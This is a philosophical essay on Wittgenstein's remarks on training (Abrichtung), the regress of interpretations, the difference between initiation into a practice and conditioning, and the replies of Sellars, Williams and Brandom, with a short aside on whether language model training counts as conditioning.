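# Training, second nature and initiation into a practice: how they differ from conditioning, and whether language models could be initiated

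## How can drill lead to understanding?

Human beings learn to speak, count and give reasons from other people. Adults repeat words to a child, point at things, correct, praise and make the child try again. Eventually the child can mean something by a word and can be wrong. How such training gives a child these abilities is a philosophical problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein gave it its present form in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he held that a child's entry into language begins with training and not with explanation. Later writers speak of initiation, the process by which a newcomer becomes a participant in a practice. A practice is a shared activity whose participants uphold standards of correct and incorrect performance. Psychologists speak of conditioning, an idea they developed largely through work on animals. Whether initiation involves anything more than conditioning, and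 if so what, is still disputed.

### The builders

Near the start of his book, Wittgenstein describes a language with only four words, "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". A builder calls out a word, and an assistant brings that stone. We can imagine a tribe that has no other language. To teach a child the word "slab", a teacher points to a slab, draws the child's attention to its shape and says the word. The child repeats it, then says it when the teacher points, and in time fetches the stone at the call. He thinks real children use primitive forms of language like this one when they learn to talk: "Here the teaching of language is not explanation, but training."

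Explanation could not come first, because it needs a listener who already has some language. The builder's child cannot yet ask what a thing is called, so the teacher's pointing does not define anything for her. Simpson (2013) argues in *Wittgenstein & Stage-Setting* that pointing at a cat and saying "cat" can teach the word's meaning only to a learner who already takes the gesture as pointing and the sound as naming, and who knows whether the name goes to a physical thing, a species or a number. Wittgenstein adds that the same pointing, with different training, would have produced a quite different understanding. For example, if the tribe trained its children to run from slabs when they heard "slab", the word would be a warning.

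So early learning has to rely on training. But so far the builder's child has done nothing more than a well-trained dog, which also fetches when it hears a word. A second example in the same book shows how much more there is to understanding.

### The pupil who writes 1004

Wittgenstein describes a teacher getting a pupil to write out the natural numbers. The teacher first writes the numerals for the pupil to copy, and perhaps guides the pupil's hand, but whether the pupil comes to understand depends on then continuing alone. One pupil writes digits at random. Another swaps them in pairs, 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, and the teacher will almost want to say that this pupil has understood wrongly. Wittgenstein sees no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes. He also thinks no one can specify how far a pupil must get in the series before the teacher can say the pupil has mastered it.

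The teacher next gives the order "+2", and the pupil practises it correctly up to 1000. When asked to continue, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher protests, but the pupil is puzzled, points to the earlier numbers and says this surely continues them in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, since the pupil accepts every one of them. This pupil naturally understands "add 2" as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000.

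The pupil is imaginary, but any finite set of examples does fit many rules. The formula 2n gives 2, 4, 6, 8 when n runs from 1 to 4. So does 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), because the long product is zero for each of those values. When n is 5, the product is 24, so the second formula gives 34 and the first gives 10. Multiplying the product by a suitable constant can make the fifth term any number, and a longer product does the same for the next term after a longer run of examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes the best-known variant, which comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke. A person who has only ever added numbers below 57 may always have meant by "+" a function called quaddition, which agrees with addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Every sum the person has done fits both functions.

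A teacher who states the rule as well as giving examples still can't rule out misunderstanding. If the teacher says "write the next but one number after every number", a pupil who took "add 2" in an odd way can take these words in an odd way too. The same is true of an algebraic formula, a picture in the mind, or a chart that shows how to apply the picture. Each needs an interpretation, and that interpretation needs another. This is the regress of interpretations. In Wittgenstein's image, an interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". He concludes, paradoxically, that if one can make any action out to accord with the rule, one can also make it out to conflict with the rule, so talk of accord and conflict loses its sense.

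Kripke read this paradox as a sceptical argument against the ordinary idea of meaning. The philosopher John McDowell thinks it comes from a false picture of what grasping a rule must be. *Wittgenstein on Going On* (Ginsborg 2020) presents both readings. The text supports McDowell on this point, because Wittgenstein immediately calls the paradox a misunderstanding. He concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that it shows in what people actually count as obeying the rule and going against it.

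Wittgenstein gives the example of a signpost. He first suggests that a walker has been trained to react to the post in a certain way and now does so. An imagined critic objects that this explains only how people came to go by the post, not what going by it consists in. Wittgenstein answers that a person can go by a signpost only where there is an established custom of using signposts. Following a rule is a practice. Rule-following could not have happened only once in history, and a person who thinks she is following a rule may be wrong. Within the practice, justifications soon run out, and after that, he says, "I obey the rule blindly."

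Custom and training together stop the regress, since neither is another interpretation, but it is less clear that they produce understanding. Wittgenstein himself asks who is right if two people react differently to the same order and training. We can learn from a regular custom which reaction is usual. The pupil also needs a sense of which reaction is correct, and drill alone may not provide it.

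### What conditioning leaves out

Psychology has a well-tested account of what drill does. Conditioning changes the probability of a response, either by pairing stimuli, as in classical conditioning, or by reward and punishment. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov had a metronome sounded before a dog's food arrived, until the sound alone made the dog salivate. A stimulus that has been conditioned in this way can then be used to condition another. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov 1927) describes an experiment in which a colleague showed such a dog a black square shortly before the metronome started. At first the square had no effect on the dog's saliva, but at its tenth showing the dog produced five and a half drops before the metronome sounded.

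In operant conditioning, the animal acts first, and the consequences affect how often it repeats the act. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner gives the standard case in *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). A hungry rat has come to associate the noise of a food dispenser with food. It happens to touch a lever, the dispenser operates, and the rat is soon pressing the lever fairly fast. If the food stops coming, the rat gradually stops pressing. If the lever works only while a light is on, the rat ends up pressing it in the light and seldom in the dark.

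Skinner denies that the rat's first touch of the lever was an attempt at anything, or that the rat had "errors" to learn from. This matters for the philosophical question because it means we can fully describe how the dog and the rat were conditioned without calling any response correct. Pressing the lever in the dark brings no food, so the rat comes to do it rarely. The experimenter may have hoped for something else, but in Skinner's theory the rat has made no mistake.

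Skinner grants that following a rule is "very different" from responding in a certain way because that response has been reinforced. But he explains rule-following by reinforcement too: people take advice only when taking advice from similar sources has had reinforcing consequences. Simpson objects that behaviourism in general can distinguish more and less successful training of responses, but has no room for a person who adopts a path as the correct one. That seems right about Skinner's description, but it does not prove that a creature with such a history of reinforcement must be unable to adopt a path as correct.

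Wittgenstein's readers rely on a distinction between acting in accord with a rule and following it. A creature acts in accord with a rule when it does what the rule requires, whatever the cause, and follows the rule when it does so because the rule requires it. A parrot could be trained to say "That's red" whenever something red is in view. The American philosopher Robert Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, is willing to suppose that such a parrot speaks in just the circumstances in which a competent human observer would. The parrot and the observer then share a reliable disposition to respond differently to red things than to other things. Wanderer, in *Parrots*, points out that Brandom repeatedly introduces his conception of mind and language by asking what separates the two.

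A parrot trained to say "red" might well do so more accurately than a small child, so the difference between them cannot be accuracy. The parrot has learned only that one response. A five-year-old who says "red" can also take the word back when the light improves, object when her brother calls the tomato green, and say that she chose a brick because it was red.

The phrase "because the rule requires it" cannot mean that the child consults an inner instruction before each use of the word, since that would restart the regress. Following a rule has to involve more than the parrot's agreement with the rule, but less than looking the answer up. The five-year-old was once a toddler who said "red" at the sight of a fire engine and could do nothing else with the word. At that age she was much closer to the parrot, and her parents responded mostly by pointing, repeating and correcting.

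### The dilemma

In *Training, Training, Training*, the philosopher Michael Luntley turns this into a choice between two unattractive options. The first is that training is only conditioning. (German speakers use Wittgenstein's word for training, *Abrichtung*, of animals, though Stickney, in *Wittgenstein's Relevance to Philosophy of Education*, disputes the animal-training reading that Luntley bases on it.) On this view, training seems to produce only accord, in the form of ever finer dispositions to respond. Human children trained this way would still end up grasping concepts when other animals do not, a striking difference that the account would not explain.

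If training instead relies on understanding the child already has, she can see what the teacher is pointing out and recognize when she is being corrected. That would explain why she improves, but it wouldn't explain how understanding begins, because it assumes a learner who already has some.

Luntley connects this second difficulty with an argument by the American philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor argued that to learn the concept red from experience, a child must experience red things as alike in the relevant respect, and that a child who does so already has the concept. He concluded that concepts are innate and that children learn only labels for them. A reader of Wittgenstein will want to say that the child learns through activity instead, by fetching red things. Luntley replies that the fetching must then have redness as its focus, and that the training was meant to produce that focus.

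Somebody who thinks that drill gradually becomes understanding still has to say what the learner has gained. Wittgenstein says of people in training to read aloud that it makes no sense, unless we adopt an arbitrary definition, to ask which was the first word they really read. This shows only that we don't have to date the change. When a man goes bald gradually, we can't date that change either, but we can say that he has lost his hair.

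The main answers differ over what turns drill into understanding. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars pointed to the teachers, who already follow the rules and shape the child's behaviour until it conforms to them. Brandom says the child comes to grasp what follows from what, so that calling a thing red commits her to its being coloured. Meredith Williams, whom Simpson quotes, holds that a beginner counts as making judgments and requests only by a "courtesy" that masters of the practice extend to her. McDowell says that upbringing gives human beings a second nature, a responsiveness to reasons that becomes as natural to them as anything inborn, and he does not think it can be explained from outside the practice. Sebastian Rödl and David Bakhurst raise the prior question of whether upbringing could bring a child to reason at all if being a reasoner were not already part of the child's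 nature. Luntley and Ginsborg look to what the learner brings. Luntley points to attention, which lets a learner acquire a new ability by practising one she already has. According to Ginsborg, a child can take "1002" to be the fitting thing to write after "1000" before she has grasped any rule that makes it so.

This argument has mostly contrasted children with parrots, and large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, don't fit easily with either. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing, then adjust it so that outputs with higher scores become more probable, much like the conditioning Skinner described. Yet the finished model will continue "add 2" past 1000, state the rule, correct someone else's sum and withdraw its own answer when a user finds a mistake. These are the behaviours that distinguished the five-year-old from the parrot.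 Some developers now also train their models on both examples of the conduct they want and written reasons for it. If conditioning can produce only accord, then either all of this is accord on a very large scale or training a model is something other than conditioning.

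## What Wittgenstein meant by training

Wittgenstein's word for training, *Abrichtung*, is normally used of animals such as dogs and horses, and it sounds harsh when applied to a child. His readers disagree about how literally to take it. If he meant it in its ordinary sense, he seems to have thought that children enter language through conditioning. But some readers think the training he describes involves standards of right and wrong from the first lesson, and so is not conditioning.

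### Taking the word literally

The education scholar Norm Friesen makes the fullest case for the literal reading in *Lost in Translation* (2017), which starts from how German speakers use Wittgenstein's word for training. The entry in the Duden, the standard German dictionary, is about training an animal, especially a dog, for particular tasks. A German-English dictionary adds breaking in a horse and training a dog to attack people. The Grimm brothers' dictionary quotes a line of Goethe's saying that the donkey Christ rode into Jerusalem would have been no better trained if someone had driven it to Mecca. Friesen adds that the word suggests breaking an animal's will. Wittgenstein used it rather than the available alternatives *Ausbildung* and *Einarbeitung*, which suggest apprenticeship and initiation.

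The choice was deliberate. In the *Brown Book*, which he dictated in English in the 1930s, Wittgenstein imagines a society whose only language is a system of orders. Adults train the children to use it "by means of example, reward, punishment, and suchlike", and he says he means "trained" in strict analogy with the training of animals. Friesen also relies on a remark in *Zettel*, a collection of Wittgenstein's cuttings, that any explanation has its foundation in training and that educators ought to remember this. In the *Investigations*, Friesen points to the contrast between training and explanation in the builders' case, and to a later passage that compares following a rule with obeying an order. Wittgenstein says there that people train us to obey orders and that we react to an order in a particular way.

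Friesen's most useful evidence comes from notes of Wittgenstein's lectures of 1932 to 1935. In these notes, training has two steps: the trainer does certain things, and the subject reacts, with the possibility of improvement. According to the notes, "nothing is omitted from the description by omitting reference to understanding". Friesen concludes that Wittgenstein wanted to discard whatever the word "understanding" might add to the right reaction.

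Friesen does not think Wittgenstein was recommending cruelty, although Wittgenstein hit his pupils while teaching in Austrian village schools in the 1920s, and once hit a boy so hard that he collapsed. Friesen compares him to Freud, who argued in *Civilization and Its Discontents* (1930) that civilized life requires people to renounce their drives. On Friesen's reading, Wittgenstein's child also begins with an animal nature opposed to rules, and adults have to impose language on it by force. What makes us human would then be "the inhumanity of our conditioning". Friesen calls this a tragic paradox, and thinks English-speaking philosophers of education have missed it because the English translation uses a milder word.

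One can read the word literally without this tragedy. Huemer (2006), in *The transition from causes to norms*, writes that newborn children are "trained (conditioned)" to react to specific stimuli in specific ways. For Huemer this is only a first stage. Once children have these reactions, they can acquire concepts and follow rules without having their will broken.

Huemer's version is easier to defend, because Friesen relies more on the single word *Abrichtung* than the German text justifies. In Wittgenstein's *Philosophische Untersuchungen*, the builders' children are *erzogen*, brought up, to fetch the stones and to react to the words. An important part of their *Abrichtung* is the teacher's pointing, which is a kind of *Lehren*, teaching, and leads to understanding only together with a particular *Unterricht*, the everyday German word for school lessons. Wittgenstein then compares the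 exercises with games like ring-a-ring-a-roses. Friesen knows about the other words, but he calls Wittgenstein's insistence on training through reward and punishment consistent and systematic. Yet Wittgenstein uses four different words within these three short remarks and mentions neither animals nor punishment. He kept the word *Abrichtung*, so this doesn't prove he had changed his mind since the *Brown Book*, but the remarks give little sign that the training breaks the child's will.

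Friesen admits that Wittgenstein describes the child's original nature only by implication, but Wittgenstein's remarks on human nature suggest that training works with it. He counts giving orders, asking questions and chatting as part of our natural history, along with walking and eating. He compares the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000, when told to add 2, to someone who naturally looks from the fingertip back to the wrist when someone points. Most children look in the direction the finger is pointing, and their teachers depend on this. Simpson describes training as modelling, nudging and encouraging, which starts from reactions the child already has.

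The lecture notes are harder to dismiss. They are about how to describe the training, and such a description can leave out the result, just as someone can describe how a baker kneads dough without mentioning the taste of the bread. So it doesn't follow from them that a child who has been through the training has nothing except a reaction. But they do support Huemer, because Wittgenstein seems to have thought that one can fully describe the first stage without crediting the child with any understanding.

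### Right and wrong from the first lesson

Jeff Stickney, another philosopher of education, objects to reading a dictionary definition into Wittgenstein's text. Even if the Greek word for virtue came from the name of Ares, the god of war, we would not learn much about Plato by reading military prowess into his dialogues wherever he writes about virtue. Stickney also thinks the remarks on training are part of Wittgenstein's attempt to explain how words can have meaning without any ultimate justification for the way we use them, rather than advice about teaching.

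Stickney's own account, set out against Luntley in *Training and Mastery of Techniques in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy* (2008), draws on the philosopher José Medina. The title of Medina's chapter *Wittgenstein's social naturalism* (2017) is a good name for the position. On this reading, adults train a child into a shared custom. The child gains what Wittgenstein calls mastery of a technique, which includes some independence in applying the rules. Stickney holds that we cannot explain this independence causally, and that it is just as real even though it began in training.

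Custom makes teaching a child words different from ordinary dog training. An owner who trains a dog to lie down at the word "sit" has made an odd choice, but the dog has learned what the owner wanted to teach. A father who trains his daughter to say "green" when she sees a ripe tomato has taught her the wrong word, even if he meant to, because custom, not the father, determines which word is correct.

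In *The Philosophy of Human Learning* (1998), Christopher Winch, a British philosopher of education, defends training against educational reformers who want children to discover things for themselves. He thinks the reformers have confused training with conditioning. Good training, he says, enables people to use a skill confidently in many different situations, and so can make them more independent. He argues that even pupils who learn by discovery use techniques that grew out of earlier training. He accepts that training gives the teacher authority over the learner. In a reply to Friesen, he argues that Wittgenstein used *Abrichtung* in his own way and for a variety of activities.

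Winch says that human training always involves language and rule-following, and so differs in kind from animal training. This may be true of a pupil learning long division. But if the learner must already use language, such training cannot be how she first acquires it. If only the teacher must use language, the contrast with animals disappears, since people also talk to the dogs they train. Giesinger (2008), in *Abrichten und Erziehen*, makes a related complaint that Winch describes the result of training but leaves the process vague.

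Giesinger agrees that training differs from conditioning, and says the difference is that training aims to produce "normative" abilities. A child must come to see some performances as correct and others as incorrect, and let this guide what she does. For example, a two-year-old will protest loudly if an adult points to a picture of an elephant and says "cat", whereas bees do not object when another bee gets its dance wrong. The child may also give a wrong name on purpose, as a joke.

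This describes well what the training has to achieve. But a child does not acquire a sense of correctness just because her parents intend her to have one. Two trainers could smile and frown at the same moments with different aims. Giesinger himself doubts that training alone can get a child started. Children imitate people who aren't trying to teach them anything, and pointing may help a child only if she can already attend to a thing together with someone else.

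Giesinger also rejects Winch's conclusion about schools, that independent discovery is a dangerous illusion. Friesen quotes this verdict as Giesinger's own account of what follows from Wittgenstein, but Giesinger is reporting Winch. Giesinger himself thinks that babies learn a good deal by themselves, but that autonomous learning, in which pupils set their own goals, becomes possible only after initiation. We therefore cannot work out from Wittgenstein's philosophy how much discovery there should be in a classroom.

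### Formulas, signposts and rows of dots

A few of the numbered remarks in the *Investigations* are good tests of the two readings. In remark 189, soon after the pupil writes 1004, an imagined critic asks whether an algebraic formula doesn't determine the steps. Wittgenstein says this might mean that education has brought people to use y = x² in a way that gives them all the same y for the same x. For people with this training, he says, the order "add 3" completely determines every step. Other people might not know what to do, or might each react confidently in a different way.

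This sounds like the literal reading. The formula "determines" the answer because training has given everybody the same reaction. In the German, Wittgenstein even writes *Erziehung (Abrichtung)*, as if upbringing and breaking-in were the same thing, though Stickney could equally say that the pairing shows how mild *Abrichtung* has become. But Wittgenstein then uses "determines" in a second way, to distinguish formulas from one another. In this sense y = x² determines a number for each x, while y ≠ x² does not, because when x is 3 it allows every number except 9. This distinction is about the form of the formulas, so finding a badly taught class could not refute it. Wittgenstein therefore does not reduce mathematical statements to facts about people's training, although he adds that each kind of formula has its own method of use, which people have to learn. Huemer could accept both halves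 of the remark.

The signpost in remark 198 is more of a problem for the literal reading, because Wittgenstein answers his critic by appealing to the custom of using signposts, rather than saying that the causal connection set up by training is enough. The *Blue Book*, from the same period as the lectures, similarly distinguishes teaching as a cause from teaching that supplies a rule. Remark 199 extends the point about custom to making reports, giving orders and playing chess, and describes understanding a language as mastering a technique.

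The social reading is right that a custom must involve more than regular behaviour. Friesen could answer that a custom is simply what many trained people regularly do, but almost everybody blinks when something flies at their eyes, and blinking is not a custom. A walker who follows the signpost in the wrong direction has made a mistake, whereas someone who doesn't blink has not. Wittgenstein does not say what more a custom involves and, as Giesinger notes, never gives a detailed account of what a practice is.

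Remark 208 is the closest Wittgenstein comes to describing a lesson. The pupil does not yet have the concepts "same", "regular" and "uniform", so the teacher cannot use those words to explain the task. The teacher shows him equal lengths and matching colours, and gets him to find and make some himself. He also learns to continue patterns, such as going on from one, two and three dots to four, five and six. The teacher does it first and the pupil copies. The teacher influences him by showing agreement, rejection, expectation and encouragement, sometimes lets him go on and sometimes holds him back, and can use a gesture to convey "and so on".

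A follower of Skinner could easily explain much of this. Agreement is a reward and rejection is a mild punishment, and together they make rows of the right length more frequent. Expectation and the gesture fit less well, because they concern rows that the pupil has not drawn yet. The teacher's nod also differs from a pellet of food. A food dispenser can go off at the wrong moment, but the pellet expresses no approval that could be withdrawn. If the teacher nods at a row that should have five dots and then notices that it has six, she will take the nod back.

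So the teacher in this remark is making judgments, and the social reading describes her better. It is less clear that the pupil has to recognize them as judgments. He might respond to her face as the rat responds to the noise of the dispenser. Wittgenstein says that the teacher communicates no less to the pupil than she knows herself, which suggests that a successful pupil learns everything she knows, but Wittgenstein doesn't say how. He also calls this lesson *Unterricht* and never *Abrichtung*, so a literal reader can reply that the breaking-in is over before the dots appear.

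### Ryle on drill

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle says that drill produces habits, while training produces intelligent capacities. A recruit learns to slope arms by repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking. Ryle treats this as a form of conditioning, and each performance of a habit is a copy of the one before. Training includes plenty of drill, but the teacher also uses criticism and example to make the pupil exercise his own judgment. Soldiers learn marksmanship and map-reading in this way, and each attempt teaches them something about how to do better.

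By this test, a pupil who has mastered "+2" has more than a habit, because he can write numbers that no one drilled into him and notice when he has skipped one. That favours Stickney and Winch on the result of training, but the process seems closer to drill. Ryle's soldier is an adult who understands what the sergeant says about his shooting, and the sergeant develops a judgment that the soldier already has, whereas Wittgenstein's child can't yet ask what a slab is called. Ryle says that children learn the alphabet and the multiplication table by drill, and Wittgenstein's first exercises, in which the child repeats words and copies numerals, look much the same.

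In Ryle's terms, the beginner starts with drill and somehow becomes fit for training. Ryle's distinction describes the two stages well, but it does not explain how the beginner gets from one to the other. We can't explain it by saying that the pupil's later attempts benefit from his earlier ones, since that is also true of the rat at the lever. Ryle's soldier improves because he thinks about what he is doing, and we still need to explain how a beginner becomes able to do that.

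### Dogs, horses and children

Most of this dispute rests on a shared assumption that training an animal is mere conditioning. Friesen applies this assumption to children, while Winch concludes from it that human training must be something else. Valeri (2025) gives some reasons to doubt it in *Bring Me an Apple!*. In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein says that he wants to regard man as an animal, a primitive creature with instinct but no reasoning. Valeri reads this as advice to look at animals to correct philosophers' tendency to imagine a person reasoning before each action. But Wittgenstein compares man with animals, not machines, and it would be odd to say that a horse trained to jump a fence does so passively or mechanically.

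Animals also limit what their trainers can do. Nobody can train a magpie the way they train a horse, and even among dogs, one that always runs away from thrown sticks may never learn to fetch. Valeri adds that training is not an intermediate step between receiving an order and carrying it out. A man asked why he brought an apple says that he was told to bring one, not that his parents trained him to obey.

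This helps answer Friesen, because if training a horse depends on what horses are inclined to do, Wittgenstein can compare children with animals without implying that anyone breaks their will. The *Brown Book* passage also looks less severe, since it lists "example" first, before reward and punishment, and learning from an example is neither Pavlov's pairing of stimuli nor Skinner's reinforcement. But the horse's activity does not show that it follows a rule, since Skinner's rat is active too. Nothing Valeri says rules out that a horse could jump with skill and enthusiasm and still have no idea that knocking down the bar is a mistake.

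Wittgenstein's other remarks on animals suggest where he thought the difference lay. He asks why a dog can't pretend to be in pain. Perhaps someone could teach it to howl on certain occasions as if it were in pain, but he says this would not be real pretence because the necessary surroundings are missing. The howl could sound exactly right, but the dog doesn't live a life in which it can deceive people, arouse their suspicion and own up. In his late notes on psychology, he contrasts the reactions we expect from an animal in training with those of a creature that can think, which may hesitate and go back over its steps.

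If this is right, the same smiles and corrections might condition a dog but initiate a child, because the child is growing into a life in which words can be right or wrong. That would explain how Wittgenstein could use an animal trainer's word without being a behaviourist. But the learner's nature must matter as well as the surroundings, since the family dog lives among the same people as the toddler and hears many of the same words, yet never protests when someone calls an elephant a cat.

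Wittgenstein's texts settle some of the dispute. He thought that explanation depends on training, that the training does not require the child to understand it, and that following a rule requires a custom as well as a reaction. This rules out Friesen's picture of language as something forced on a hostile nature, and it counts against Winch's claim that human training involves rule-following throughout. The texts are compatible both with Huemer's view that the first stage is conditioning and with the view that an adult's corrections are already more than conditioning. Wittgenstein did not say how a child gets from reacting as adults want to seeing that the reaction is correct. He did not think philosophers should put forward theories, so he may not have thought he needed to explain this. Philosophers who do want an explanation have often begun with the adults, who can tell correct reactions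 from incorrect ones before the child can.

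## Sellars, Brandom and Williams: norms held first by the teacher

A toddler who says "red" when she sees a fire engine doesn't know any rule for using the word, but her parents do. Sellars, Williams and Brandom think drill can lead to understanding because the adults who carry it out already belong to a practice, so its rules shape what the child does before she can grasp them.

### A regress about learning rules

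In "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954), Sellars argues that if learning a language were learning to obey its rules, nobody could learn a first language. A rule for the word "red" might be "Call red things 'red'". This rule is a sentence about a word, so it belongs to a language for talking about words, which logicians call a metalanguage. To obey the rule, in the sense of knowing what it demands and acting on that knowledge, a learner must already understand the metalanguage. But she could only have learned the metalanguage by learning to obey its rules, which belong to a third language that she would have had to learn first, and so on without end.

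The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 has heard the order "+2" and has to take it in some way, but Sellars's learner has no language in which to hear the order, so she can't yet misunderstand anything.

Sellars thinks children do more than conform to the rules, because a creature might conform by accident, and it is no accident that a child agrees with her parents about what is red. Since a child can do this without having any rule in mind, he describes something between conforming and obeying, which he calls pattern-governed behaviour. Such behaviour shows a pattern because something has selected or reinforced the pattern, not because the agent intends it. His example is the dance by which a honeybee shows other bees where nectar is. The bee does not plan the dance. But bees whose movements made up such a dance found more food and left more descendants, so today's bee wiggles as it does partly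 because of the whole pattern.

Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as Functional Classification*, adds that trainers can do deliberately what natural selection did for the bees. Parents encourage some of a child's sounds and discourage others, and she ends up with a pattern that they had in mind and she did not. The discouraging matters because Sellars thinks that what speakers avoid saying is much more important to the meaning of their words than what they regularly say. If Tom is ready to say "It is raining and it is not raining", even when the weather matters to him, then we can't report that he said it was not raining, only that he made the noises.

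### What ought to be and what someone ought to do

A trainer needs to know what pattern to aim at, and here Sellars distinguishes two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do rule requires someone to perform an action, such as shutting a gate, while an ought-to-be rule specifies how things should be. His example of the second kind, in a 1969 paper, is that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. No clock can obey this rule, but people who accept it have a reason to wind and repair clocks, so it gives rise to ought-to-do rules for them. Some ought-to-be rules are about people, such as the rule that we ought to feel sorrow for a friend whose mother has died, although nobody can feel sorrow just by deciding to.

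The word "red" works the same way. A mother knows that English speakers ought to respond to red things, in reasonable light, by saying or thinking that they are red. So she holds up an apple, says "red", and smiles when her son repeats it. When he calls a banana "red", she shakes her head and says "yellow". She is obeying an ought-to-do rule: since children ought to end up responding this way, she ought to bring this about. Her son comes to conform to the ought-to-be rule without obeying any rule himself. But the rule helps to explain why he conforms, because his mother had it in mind when she taught him.

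O'Shea (2018), in *Inferentialism, Naturalism, and the Ought-To-Bes of Perceptual Cognition*, stresses that ordinary causes still operate under such rules. Red apples cause the child's response through his sensations, and social reinforcement keeps the response reliable. Sellars thinks that parents also have to establish patterns that lead from one remark to another, such as "Lightning, so shortly thunder", and from words to deeds. For example, a person who says "I will now raise my hand", and means it, normally raises it.

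So the boy says "red" because a rule requires it, in a new sense that depends on his mother's knowledge of the rule rather than his own. But this can't be all there is to following a rule, since the same kind of explanation applies to a guide dog, which stops at the kerb because its trainer knew that guide dogs ought to stop there. Sellars accepts that a beginner conforms to the rules without grasping them. The boy differs from the dog in what he does later. At four he tells his sister that the banana is yellow. Later he catches his own mistakes, and one day he may teach children of his own. In Sellars's terms, he starts as someone whom others train and criticise, and becomes someone who can train and criticise others and himself.

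Sellars thinks children learn words for things and words about words together, rather than adding the second on top of the first like layers of a cake. A child hears "no" and "say please" from the start, along with "apple". In his view, she gropes toward all of these uses at once until they begin to fit together.

A child who masters the language does not start to obey a rule each time she speaks. Nobody decides to see an apple as red, and Sellars holds that perceptual judgments, inferences and acts of will remain pattern-governed throughout life. He imagines two men, Jones and Smith. Jones thinks "All men are mortal, so no non-mortals are men." Smith reasons that if he is entitled to say that all men are mortal, he is entitled to say that no non-mortals are men, and then he says both. They produce the same two sentences in the same order, but only Jones has inferred one from the other, while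 Smith has worked out what he may say. We could add that Smith needs Jones's ability too, since he has to infer his second entitlement from his first, and if every such inference needed a further permission, he could never complete one.

In Sellars's account, the child's early responses stay the same in kind, and she acquires many others, including responses to what she and other people say.

### The courtesy of masters

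Sellars says that we at first classify a child's noises as words "only by courtesy and anticipation". Twenty years later, Williams (1994) used the idea of courtesy to make a bolder claim in *The Significance of Learning in Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy*.

Lecture notes on Williams's paper, the University of Warwick's *Peters and Initiation/ Williams and the 'courtesy' of elders* (2016), describe the problem that led her to write it. As Simpson's example of pointing at a cat showed, a child can learn a name from a definition only if she already knows a good deal about how names work, including that "Anna" fits into "Anna is taller than Sally" but not "Anna is made in China". Williams calls such abilities normative because they concern how one ought to use a word. She thinks the first training requires only an ability to respond to conditioning, so she faces the first half of Luntley's dilemma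 and has to explain how a child could acquire normative abilities by exercising this simpler one.

Williams answers that a beginner's utterances count as judgments or requests because the people around her, who have already mastered the practice, give them that status. For example, a toddler says "milk" and her father pours some. When she pushes the cup away, he says, "But you asked for milk!" He has treated the sound as a request and is now holding her to it. Similarly, a small girl who pushes a bishop along a diagonal has made a chess move if her grandfather answers with one of his own, even if she only liked the look of the bishop.

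For Sellars, the courtesy lies in how we describe the child. We call her noises words because we expect them to become words soon. Williams thinks the courtesy affects what the child has done. The toddler really has asked for milk, though she could not have done so without someone to take her noise as a request.

This fits Williams's wider reading of Wittgenstein. In *Blind Obedience*, Williams says that the basic problem of the *Philosophical Investigations* is "normative similarity", or what makes two things the same when there is a right answer about whether they are. The pupil who writes 1004, for example, sincerely believes that he is going on in the same way as before. In *Normative Naturalism*, Williams argues that our more sophisticated uses of language rest on basic judgments of similarity, and that we should look to the relation between novice and master for a way to reconcile causes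 with norms. We can explain the novice's response by its causes and rely on the master to know whether it was right.

### Why a norm is not a regularity

Even if the adults set the standard, the correct use of a word is not just the use people regularly make of it. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom argues against equating the two, a view he calls regularism. Suppose a girl has called a fire engine, a tomato and a brick red, and now she calls an orange red. If the regularity is that she calls red things red, the orange is an exception. But her record also fits the regularity that she calls red things and oranges red, and then the orange is no exception. As the quaddition example showed, any finite record fits many regularities, so we can always find one that makes the latest performance regular. If being correct were the same as being regular, nobody could make a mistake. To say she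 was wrong to call the orange red, we must already have decided which regularity she ought to keep to, and we can't work that out from her record.

Regularism can't explain correctness by picking out the simplest regularity in a person's behaviour. A boy who says "walked", "jumped" and "goed" is using the simplest rule for the English past tense, but "goed" is wrong. Appealing to everyone's habits handles this case, since other people say "went", but a whole village can regularly call a poisonous mushroom edible. Appealing to what people are disposed to say in cases that have not come up doesn't help either, because people are also disposed to make mistakes, such as calling a grey coat blue in poor light.

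Brandom looks instead at how people treat one another's performances. He imagines a community in which anyone who enters a certain hut must carry a leaf from a particular kind of tree. Its members have no words for this rule, but they treat going in without a leaf as incorrect by beating anyone who does it. The norm is implicit in what they do, and they need no metalanguage to uphold it. Brandom can therefore avoid Sellars's regress among the teachers as well as the pupils.

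Sanctions improve on regularity because they involve someone who takes a performance to be wrong. But they don't explain what being wrong is, and Brandom doesn't claim that they do. The beatings, too, are a finite record that fits many different rules. The guards may also beat a man because they failed to see his leaf. We then have to ask whether he deserved the beating, which is again a question about what is correct. Brandom points out that a sanction need not be a beating. Someone who enters without a leaf might instead lose the right to attend a festival, which changes what he may properly do. O'Shea quotes Brandom's remark that it could be "norms all the way down". Brandom claims there only that one can interpret a community this way, though O'Shea thinks the context suggests that Brandom accepts the view himself.

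A father's frown therefore cannot make "red" the wrong word for an orange, however well it trains his daughter. The frown expresses his judgment that the word is wrong, and he could be mistaken. Strange lamplight might have misled him about the orange's color, for example, and his daughter may one day correct him.

### More than a reliable response

Sanctions alone could train a parrot to squawk "That's red" when English speakers would say it. Brandom thinks the parrot would still not be saying that anything was red, because its squawk has no consequences for what else it accepts. It doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as a reason to conclude "That's coloured". Brandom calls such connections inferential articulation. He holds that understanding a concept means being able to tell, in practice, what follows from applying it and what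 applying it follows from. Sellars made a similar point in 1957, writing that words describe objects, rather than merely label them, only because they locate the objects in a "space of implications".

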